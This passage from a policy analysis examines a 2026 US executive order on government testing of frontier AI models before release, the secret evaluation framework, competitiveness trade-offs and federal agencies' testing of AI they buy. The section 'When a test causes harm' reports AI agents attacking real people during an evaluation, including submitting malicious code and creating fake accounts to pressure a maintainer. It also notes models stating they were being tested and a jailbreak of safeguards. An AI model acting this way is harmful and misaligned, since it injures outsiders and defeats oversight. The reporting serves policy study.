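The order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision. Officials need some access to the model to run the benchmark, presumably before the 30 days start. A developer that wants to follow the whole procedure may therefore need to approach the government well over a month before its partners get the model.

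### Thirty days before what?

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Many reports said, correctly, that companies would give the government access before public release, but left out the earlier release to trusted partners. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking for previews of powerful models before their release to the public.

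Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March, and to everyone else on 30 April. The government could get access as early as 1 March, 60 days before the public release. If the public release were on 1 April instead, the government would have had the model for only a month by then. The order doesn't set how long the partners have the model before the public does. The government's head start over the partners can be at most 30 days, but the order sets no minimum, so officials might get only a weekend.

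The word "other" in "other trusted partners" suggests that Trump's officials saw the government as the first of several early users. That fits the order, which is mostly about defence. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power station, the operator would want to find and fix them before criminals can use the same model. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check suspected flaws and decide which to fix first.

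Anthropic had already released a model this way in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive security work. The order makes the government a partner in such a release and lets it help choose the other participants.

That choice could affect competition between companies that use AI. A bank with early access to the best model can secure its systems sooner than its rivals, and may learn to use the model for other work. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework might create a tiered system in which certain companies regularly get the most capable models first.

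### How voluntary is it?

According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Companies also have reasons to be wary. Officials may ask how a model works, what data went into it and what the company's own red teams found. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against misuse by insiders, but it leaves the terms to be negotiated later. The research service also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract hackers.

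Staying out may be difficult in practice. Ropes & Gray expected that if most large developers joined, the rest could face informal pressure or reputational damage, and the framework could become a standard everyone has to meet. The administration has also shown it will act outside the voluntary system. The research service mentioned in its July 2026 summary of the order that officials had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers will probably consider that episode when deciding whether to cooperate.

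### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was ready but gave no details of the measurements or of how the government would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. The White House also did not say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

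On 4 August, officials went through the White House's AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three people told the news site Axios that only companies that take part will see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). That excludes American allies as well as the public.

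The framework exempts open models, according to a press report by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is fairly easy to defend. Open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability about four to seven months after the best closed ones, so a closed model with the same skills may already have gone through the process. The strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which would be very unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

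But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it or make them install a fix. If a model is capable enough to be dangerous, testing it before release is therefore more valuable if its weights will be open. The exemption makes sense only while open-weight models remain behind closed ones in capability.

The NSA's deputy director discussed the programme in late August but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

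By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Announcing the suit, Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. The order gives officials no such power, but without the framework's text, outsiders can't check whether companies have privately accepted stricter conditions.

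The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to release the framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government cited national security, commercial secrets, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of advice within the government.

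The refusal was more informative than the blacked-out pages, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026.
- The record that the government cites on its legal authority is a draft of an executive order from 24 May, also seven pages long.
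- The other 28 records, 46 pages in total, are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. Their dates run from 25 June to 17 September.

The messages show that officials were approving trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework. They also suggest that the government has treated at least one model as covered. According to the government, the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. So the developers probably propose their own customers and officials approve them. That would be quick, and the companies would be dealing with people they know. But a rural hospital that isn't already a customer of a frontier developer would need another way to become a trusted partner.

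In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November. Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the basic rules, such as how long a review lasts and what happens if a company disagrees with the NSA.

### When a test causes harm

Testing a model before release can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during what UK AISI called a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.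 The institute said no harm resulted, and it changed its testing procedures.

This was possible because the testers had switched off a very capable model's safeguards against hacking and connected the model to the internet. These conditions are common in tests of dangerous abilities. Companies have had similar accidents in their own tests. Rozen reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems, in addition to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

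Warning the model may not be enough. When the British institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Testers can instead cut the model off from the internet, but that makes the test less realistic and may make it easier for the model to detect. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much safer they are.

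In autumn 2026 the US centre, by then called CAISSI, published guidance on such accidents titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It covers preparing for and responding to incidents during both the training and testing of models.

The centre was already working on the subject before the British accident. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to help add AI to the standards and procedures that organisations use when their computer systems fail or come under attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation from May, quoted the plan's reason, which was to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems failed. The autumn guidance covers an earlier stage, when a model is still with its developer or its testers.

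NIST's long-standing advice on computer security divides the handling of an incident into preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. In a test of a hacking agent, preparation would include checking that the agent cannot reach real systems and deciding who has the authority to stop it. Detection would mean watching the agent's actions during the test, because reading the logs the next day would be too late to prevent an attack. To contain an incident, the testers might cut the agent's connection and cancel any passwords it had obtained. They would also have to tell the owners of any system it had entered, who may not have known about the test.

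## Does testing before release slow American companies down?

In May 2026 President Trump refused to sign an executive order on AI testing because he thought it might cause the United States to lose its lead. The White House had invited the heads of five large AI companies to a ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump said the country was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

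The draft order would have let developers give the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before releasing it to trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The revised order that Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days. Lennett (2026) compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found that little else had changed.

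The industry was divided. Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks is said to have warned Trump that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow American developers and hand China the lead. That conclusion depends on four claims:

- Government review delays releases.
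- Rivals don't wait.
- The American lead is short enough for the delay to matter.
- Developers can't make up the lost time.

### Have government tests delayed any releases?

In the best-documented case, two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Voluntary testing had apparently gone on for nearly two years without such a request.

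OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview by 26 June. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026), so the restricted period lasted about two weeks.

The real delay may have been shorter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the public launch. If OpenAI had planned that work anyway, the government's request added almost no time, but if OpenAI was only filling a wait it couldn't avoid, the request delayed the launch by the full two weeks. OpenAI disliked the arrangement and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

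Companies have held back models for longer on their own initiative. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its own safety rules require stricter safeguards. It slowed the model's development and expanded its testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI began the phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nearly four weeks later (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). At the end of that month it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026).

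Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, postponing its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The government may have influenced these decisions. White House officials briefed companies on the new testing framework the same week OpenAI slowed Astra, although one official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Still, in the public record, companies' own safety work has caused longer delays than government tests have.

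A government test also doesn't have to delay a release by its full length, because it can run alongside the developer's own tests. If a developer needs three weeks for safety tests once a model is ready, and officials start the same day and use all 30 days, the government adds nine days. Running the tests together works only if officials get a nearly finished model, because results for an early version may not hold for the released one.

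CAISI's capacity could be a bigger problem than the length of any one review. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that it had the resources to handle a queue of models. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who said that companies had once released six models in three months. At that pace, if every review took the maximum time, officials would be reviewing two models at once under a 30-day limit and six under a 90-day limit. The real numbers should be lower, because only models with unusual hacking ability qualify. But a team that can handle only one model at a time would soon create delays that the order doesn't mention.

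The 30-day window could also delay access to new capabilities for businesses that use AI, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises companies to check how early government access might affect their plans. Such planning is difficult without knowing how long a review will take, and Axios reported that companies still had questions about this after the August briefings.

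### Do rivals wait?

Whether testing puts an American company behind its domestic rivals depends on which companies take part. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hold back their most capable models for 30 days, none of them gains an advantage over the others. A company that doesn't take part can release up to 30 days sooner. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept this disadvantage for participants in their defence of the draft order.

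Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it weakened a commitment to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its controls. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own anyway, which Amodei described as a way to set an example and put pressure on the rest of the industry.

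Chinese developers aren't part of the American testing process, so the claim that rivals don't wait is mostly right about them. However, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026.

That release came while OpenAI was holding Astra back, so it is a small natural test of the fear that a rival will use a pause to catch up. Z.ai improved its position, but its new model was still six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI evidently kept its place at the front despite the four-week pause. It may have lost customers because of the pause, but that is harder to see from outside.

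### How much of the lead would a review use up?

Estimates of the American lead in overall ability range from about two to ten months. The table compares several leads with the three review periods debated in May. The percentages are simple divisions, not findings from a study. They assume that the review delays the public release by its full length and that rivals keep to their own schedules.

| Length of review | Share of an 8-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 3-month lead |
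|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6% | 8% | 15% |
| 30 days | 12% | 16% | 33% |
| 90 days | 37% | 49% | 99% |

Trump's worry about the May draft looks reasonable if the lead is three months, since a full 90-day review would have used up nearly all of it. If the lead is eight months, a 30-day review would use up about an eighth of it. That could still reasonably be considered too much to give up, but it wouldn't let China catch up. The uncertainty about the lead also matters more than the choice between 14 and 30 days, since the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone differ by nearly six months.

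These leads measure the time between public releases, so a review that delays an American release can shrink the measured lead without changing what either country's engineers know how to do. The delay may even slow some rivals. If Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, as researchers at Graphistry suspected of GLM-5.2, they can't start copying a new model until they have access to it.

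A company selling AI, though, earns money from its public lead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after it released GPT-5.6. If a model would otherwise be the best on the market for eight weeks, a 30-day review that delays only its developer, and not the competitor, would cut that lead to less than four weeks.

### Do the delays add up?

A fixed review period normally delays every release by the same amount, so the delays don't accumulate. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and officials then test each one for 30 days before release. Without the review, the first four models would come out on days 0, 90, 180 and 270. With it, they come out on days 30, 120, 210 and 300. The fourth model is 30 days late, just like the first, because engineers work on each new model while officials test the one before.

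The result changes if the developer needs something from one release in order to build the next. It might need revenue to pay for computing power, or records of how customers use the model. Let H be the length of the wait, and let s be the share of each wait that also sets back work on the next model. Then:

delay of the nth model = H + (n − 1) × s × H

If each model waits 30 days, the fourth model is 30 days late when none of the earlier waits carry over (s = 0), 48 days late when a fifth of each carries over, and 120 days late when all of it does. Large companies with several models on sale are probably near the low end of this range, because their older models keep bringing in money and feedback. A start-up waiting to sell its first product could be much closer to the top.

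A developer can lose sales with every release even when the technical delay doesn't grow. In the example above, where a competitor avoids the review, each new model loses its 30 days at the top.

Anthropic's history offers some evidence that a company can recover from delaying a release. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to start a race. ChatGPT then came out and took the market's attention. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had "real commercial consequences". Yet Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world, so the delay did not permanently set it back technically. This is one company's experience, and we are less likely to hear from a developer that never recovered from a similar delay.

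### Holding back a product and holding back its use inside the company

Under the June order, a developer can keep using a covered model itself while officials test it. During the 30 days, the model can write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This is the main reason to expect that a review before public release will do limited damage to America's technical lead.

Restricting internal use could slow a company down much more than holding back public releases, because the delay can carry over from each model to the next. Amodei said Anthropic would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones. If every new model depended entirely on its predecessor, four such waits in a row would put development eight weeks behind, while a 30-day hold on public releases alone would leave it only 30 days behind after the same four models. Eight weeks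 is an upper limit, since engineers could do other work during the waits or train with an older model.

Companies themselves chose most of the restrictions on internal use that they have described in 2026. During the Astra pause, OpenAI stopped internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and one of its engineers told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Anthropic limited its employees' use of the model it delayed in November while it strengthened its monitoring.

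But some of the worst recent accidents happened before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, and have seen little of the risks from developers' internal systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review timed to the public launch could have come too late to prevent the break-in. A test that doesn't cover internal use does little harm to competitiveness partly because it doesn't address this risk.

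The paper's remedy is to give independent evaluators access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems, usually in the developer's offices. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture on similar terms. Evaluators who work alongside the developer's staff don't have to delay a launch, though they'd presumably want the power to object if they found something serious.

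### What a forced withdrawal cost Anthropic

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought a review was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, in part because a serious AI-based attack could lead an unprepared government to panic and overreact. The government then forced a withdrawal that June, although no attack had taken place. The Congressional Research Service treats the withdrawal as an example of how the administration controls advanced AI outside the voluntary review.

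Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the government used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

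According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

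This withdrawal was shorter than a full 30-day review, but it was probably more disruptive because it interrupted people who had already begun to rely on the model and affected Anthropic's own employees. The fix also has a lasting drawback, since the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Testing before release had not prevented any of this. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped its own teams attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. With a longer review, testers might have found Amazon's technique, and Anthropic could then have built the filter without cutting anyone off. But if Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the problem was the lack of an agreed system for judging how serious a finding is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft,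 Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

Anthropic is the main source for most of these details and had a strong interest in making the flaw look minor. It says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Officials did not explain their concern in detail in the directive.

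A rough calculation shows how bad an accident would have to be for a review to save time on average. A review pays for itself in time if:

reduction in the chance of an accident × days an accident would cost > days the review adds

Suppose an accident would take a model off the market for 180 days. A review that delays release by 30 days would have to cut the chance of such an accident by about 17 percentage points to make up for the delay, which is a large reduction for any test to achieve. If the review overlaps with the company's own work and adds only five days, a cut of about three points is enough. A 30-day delay could never save time by preventing a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's. This calculation understates the value of a good test because it counts only the developer's time and omits the harm an accident might do to the public and to other AI companies.

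Both critics and supporters of the order can find some support in officials' request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. The request came less than two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, and a source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sacks had warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, and OpenAI's experience looked roughly like that from the outside. A White House official denied it, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models.

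But the agencies had not finished the framework when officials intervened in either case. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that if the order was killed, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. They also thought uncertainty about the risks of new models could make large companies slower to adopt them. On that view, some of the delay in June came from the lack of settled rules. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret framework has made reviews more predictable since August.

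### Do companies act on what testers find?

A delay is easier to justify if it leads to a safer product. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the broadest attempt to check whether outside tests make products safer. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

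The researchers then classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

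They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little better. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, which can include flaws that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the tester. CAISI's confidential reports to developers make such silence more likely. OpenAI's public account of the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent appears to be the kind of response the researchers were looking for, but few companies have reason to write one. The figure also covers academic papers and tests of models already on sale, so it is weak evidence of how often companies respond to CAISI in particular.

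Even so, the study weakens the case for a long fixed review. If companies rarely act on what testers find, a month's wait delays the launch and improves little. If they do act but keep it private, nobody outside the company can show that the wait was worthwhile. The Belfer researchers favour formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. That could delay a launch when testers find a serious flaw, but a model without one could be released as soon as testing ended. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests that even a required fix would not always take long.

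## How do federal agencies test AI before they buy or use it?

A federal agency that wants to use AI needs to know fairly specific things, such as whether a product can sort benefit claims accurately enough to rely on. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the rules for finding out. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) summarises M-25-22 as guidance on buying AI responsibly and cost-effectively. OMB had replaced neither memorandum by late June 2026.

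The rules also favour American companies directly. The Trump administration's OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), made it policy to buy as much American AI as the law allows.

### Which uses need a test

OMB requires testing only for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This covers a tool used to decide who gets a loan, but not one that summarises meetings. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, traffic control, hiring and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a tool in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition has to tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

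Tests must reflect the conditions in which staff will use the system. Agencies often can't inspect the inner workings of a product they buy, so OMB lets them query it and check the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The second method takes less work but is easier to abuse, because the vendor could train the product on the test data. OMB separately advises agencies to check whether vendors have done this.

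The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system but can't delegate that power. The officer must determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Each waiver needs a new certification every year and a public summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules, and M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system.

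### How well agencies have complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to follow the rules for every high-impact use or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies about their progress. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

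The public record is much thinner. Most agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI, and the 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally, counts what the agencies reported about the safeguards for those 445:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Nothing stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 318 |
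| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Review by someone outside the project | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Monitoring during use | 40 | 87 | 318 |
| Training for operators | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Appeals for people affected | 16 | 78 | 317 |

An agency may have tested a system even if the inventory entry for testing is blank. The VA, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, was among the agencies that met the deadline, according to FedScoop. But only 127 entries government-wide include any information about testing, so at least 88 of the VA's must be blank. The department may have tested those systems without recording it, or finished the work after it filed its inventory. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the VA had given more detail about its safeguards the year before.

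The words "principal basis" also leave agencies a lot of discretion. A caseworker who reads an AI's fraud score and then makes the decision could honestly say the score was only one factor, even if they nearly always follow it. The Biden administration's rules had covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Friedler argued that officials can tell much more easily whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put 110 uses into a new category for AI that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency says is not.

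Most of the riskier uses kept their label when the definition changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those the Biden rules had covered, 175 were still labeled high-impact and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

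In January 2026 the Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In an audit, the agency's inspector general considered this a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot might have been exempt from mandatory testing anyway, but only if the chief AI officer certified the exemption. The inspector general also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had left this one out of its inventory. The agency accepted all six of the audit's recommendations.

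Officials elsewhere are narrowing the high-impact category further. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with OMB's list of high-impact uses, which includes pre-employment screening, unless a person actually makes the decision.

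### Trying out models on USAi

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi so that federal employees can try AI models before deciding what to buy. They can use several companies' models through a chatbot or connect the models to their own software. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes a console that records how models perform and collects data on safety and bias. An agency can run the same tests on each model, compare the answers side by side and export the results for auditors. For example, an office that answers letters from the public could give 500 old letters to three models and count the mistakes in their replies.

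Under its March 2026 agreement with GSA, the testing centre, then called CAISI, helps GSA and other agencies develop ways to evaluate AI's performance, security and functionality in employees' real work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two bodies also planned guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA expected help choosing benchmarks and interpreting their results. So CAISI mainly supplies methods, and each agency still has to decide whether a model is good enough for its own purpose.

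### Grok's route to approval

The best-documented case is Grok, a family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI. GSA approves models by family. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the testing in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers first run a model without a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions), then with one, and finally with a "negative" one. The results go to a safety board.

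GSA and xAI met in June 2025 to discuss a deal. In July, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, and the deal reportedly fell through. GSA's safety team then tried to reproduce the problem in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for its cause and tested the models for systematic bias. The office of the chief data officer concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. In September, GSA announced that agencies could buy it for 42 cents until March 2027, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025).

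But Grok was not among the models on USAi, and it was still missing early in 2026, so an agency could buy Grok even though its staff couldn't try it on the government's own platform. Grok was left out mainly because of safety concerns, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). An internal GSA report found that Grok's failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

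The two decisions may be consistent, because Grok 4 could be acceptable with the right instructions and filters and unsafe without them. In that case, a buyer would need to know exactly which set-up GSA had tested, not just that the model passed.

### Grok at the Defense Department

The Defense Department tested Grok too, but the results had less effect on its decision. In November 2024 the NSA, which is part of the department, carried out a classified review of several language models. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. That put some parts of the department off Grok. During the Biden administration, the department's AI office had declined to pursue the model for reasons that included weak safeguards, hard-to-trace training data, and too little red teaming by xAI. People who had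 reviewed Grok for the government also said recent tests had found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. But officials found it good at playing an adversary, which is useful in war games.

In July 2025 the department awarded a contract worth up to $200 million to xAI and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its responsible AI team later circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. Early in 2026 the department nevertheless said it would soon put Grok on GenAI.mil, its official AI platform. The head of the responsible AI team had just left, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the newspaper's sources.

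Contract terms probably mattered too, since xAI had agreed to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic had refused. Critics also doubted the department had left enough time for testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said evaluations usually take significantly longer than the schedule of the four contracts allowed. She also pointed out in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the department had recently halved its operational testing office.

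### Testing models on data they have not seen

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, could eventually give buyers better evidence. Developers volunteer models, and NIST invites other organisations to supply a private dataset and a task. It then measures how well leading models perform the task on that data. A hospital, for instance, could find out which models read its scans well without building its own test or giving vendors its data.

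According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules can take part, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. It publishes every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, which helps buyers but may keep vendors with weaker products away.

The programme started with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, all for one open model from autumn 2025 that NIST identifies only as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better.

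| Field | What the model has to do | Number of items | Measure | First score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum devices | Say whether a chart shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Genomics | Judge from an image whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 |

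The genomics score is worse than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would wrongly accept half of the incorrect sets and wrongly reject half of the correct ones, for an average error rate of 0.50. The 95% confidence interval for the model's error rate is 0.549 to 0.572, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The quantum score looks no better. The model has to give a probability for each of the three possibilities. If NIST averages the three squared errors, as is usual, a model that always gave each possibility a probability of one third would score at most 0.22. The public safety score is more encouraging, but its meaning depends on how NIST weights a missed emergency against a false alarm.

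A laboratory considering using this model unmodified would learn a lot from those figures, but few other buyers would. NIST warns that scores on its tasks may not carry over to new ones, and it doesn't endorse any product. It eventually wants hundreds of tests, but in the first phase it will accept very few new tests and models.

NIST's work on manufacturing is at an even earlier stage, and a factory manager can't yet look up which system works best on a production line. When NIST announced its two centres with MITRE, it named no product to test and no measure of success. It also planned a separate institute for AI in manufacturing, with up to $70 million of its own money over five years and at least as much from outside the federal government. In August 2026 NIST (2026) added two projects for the MITRE centres from the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Energy Department to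 speed up science with AI.

### Why a test before use is not enough

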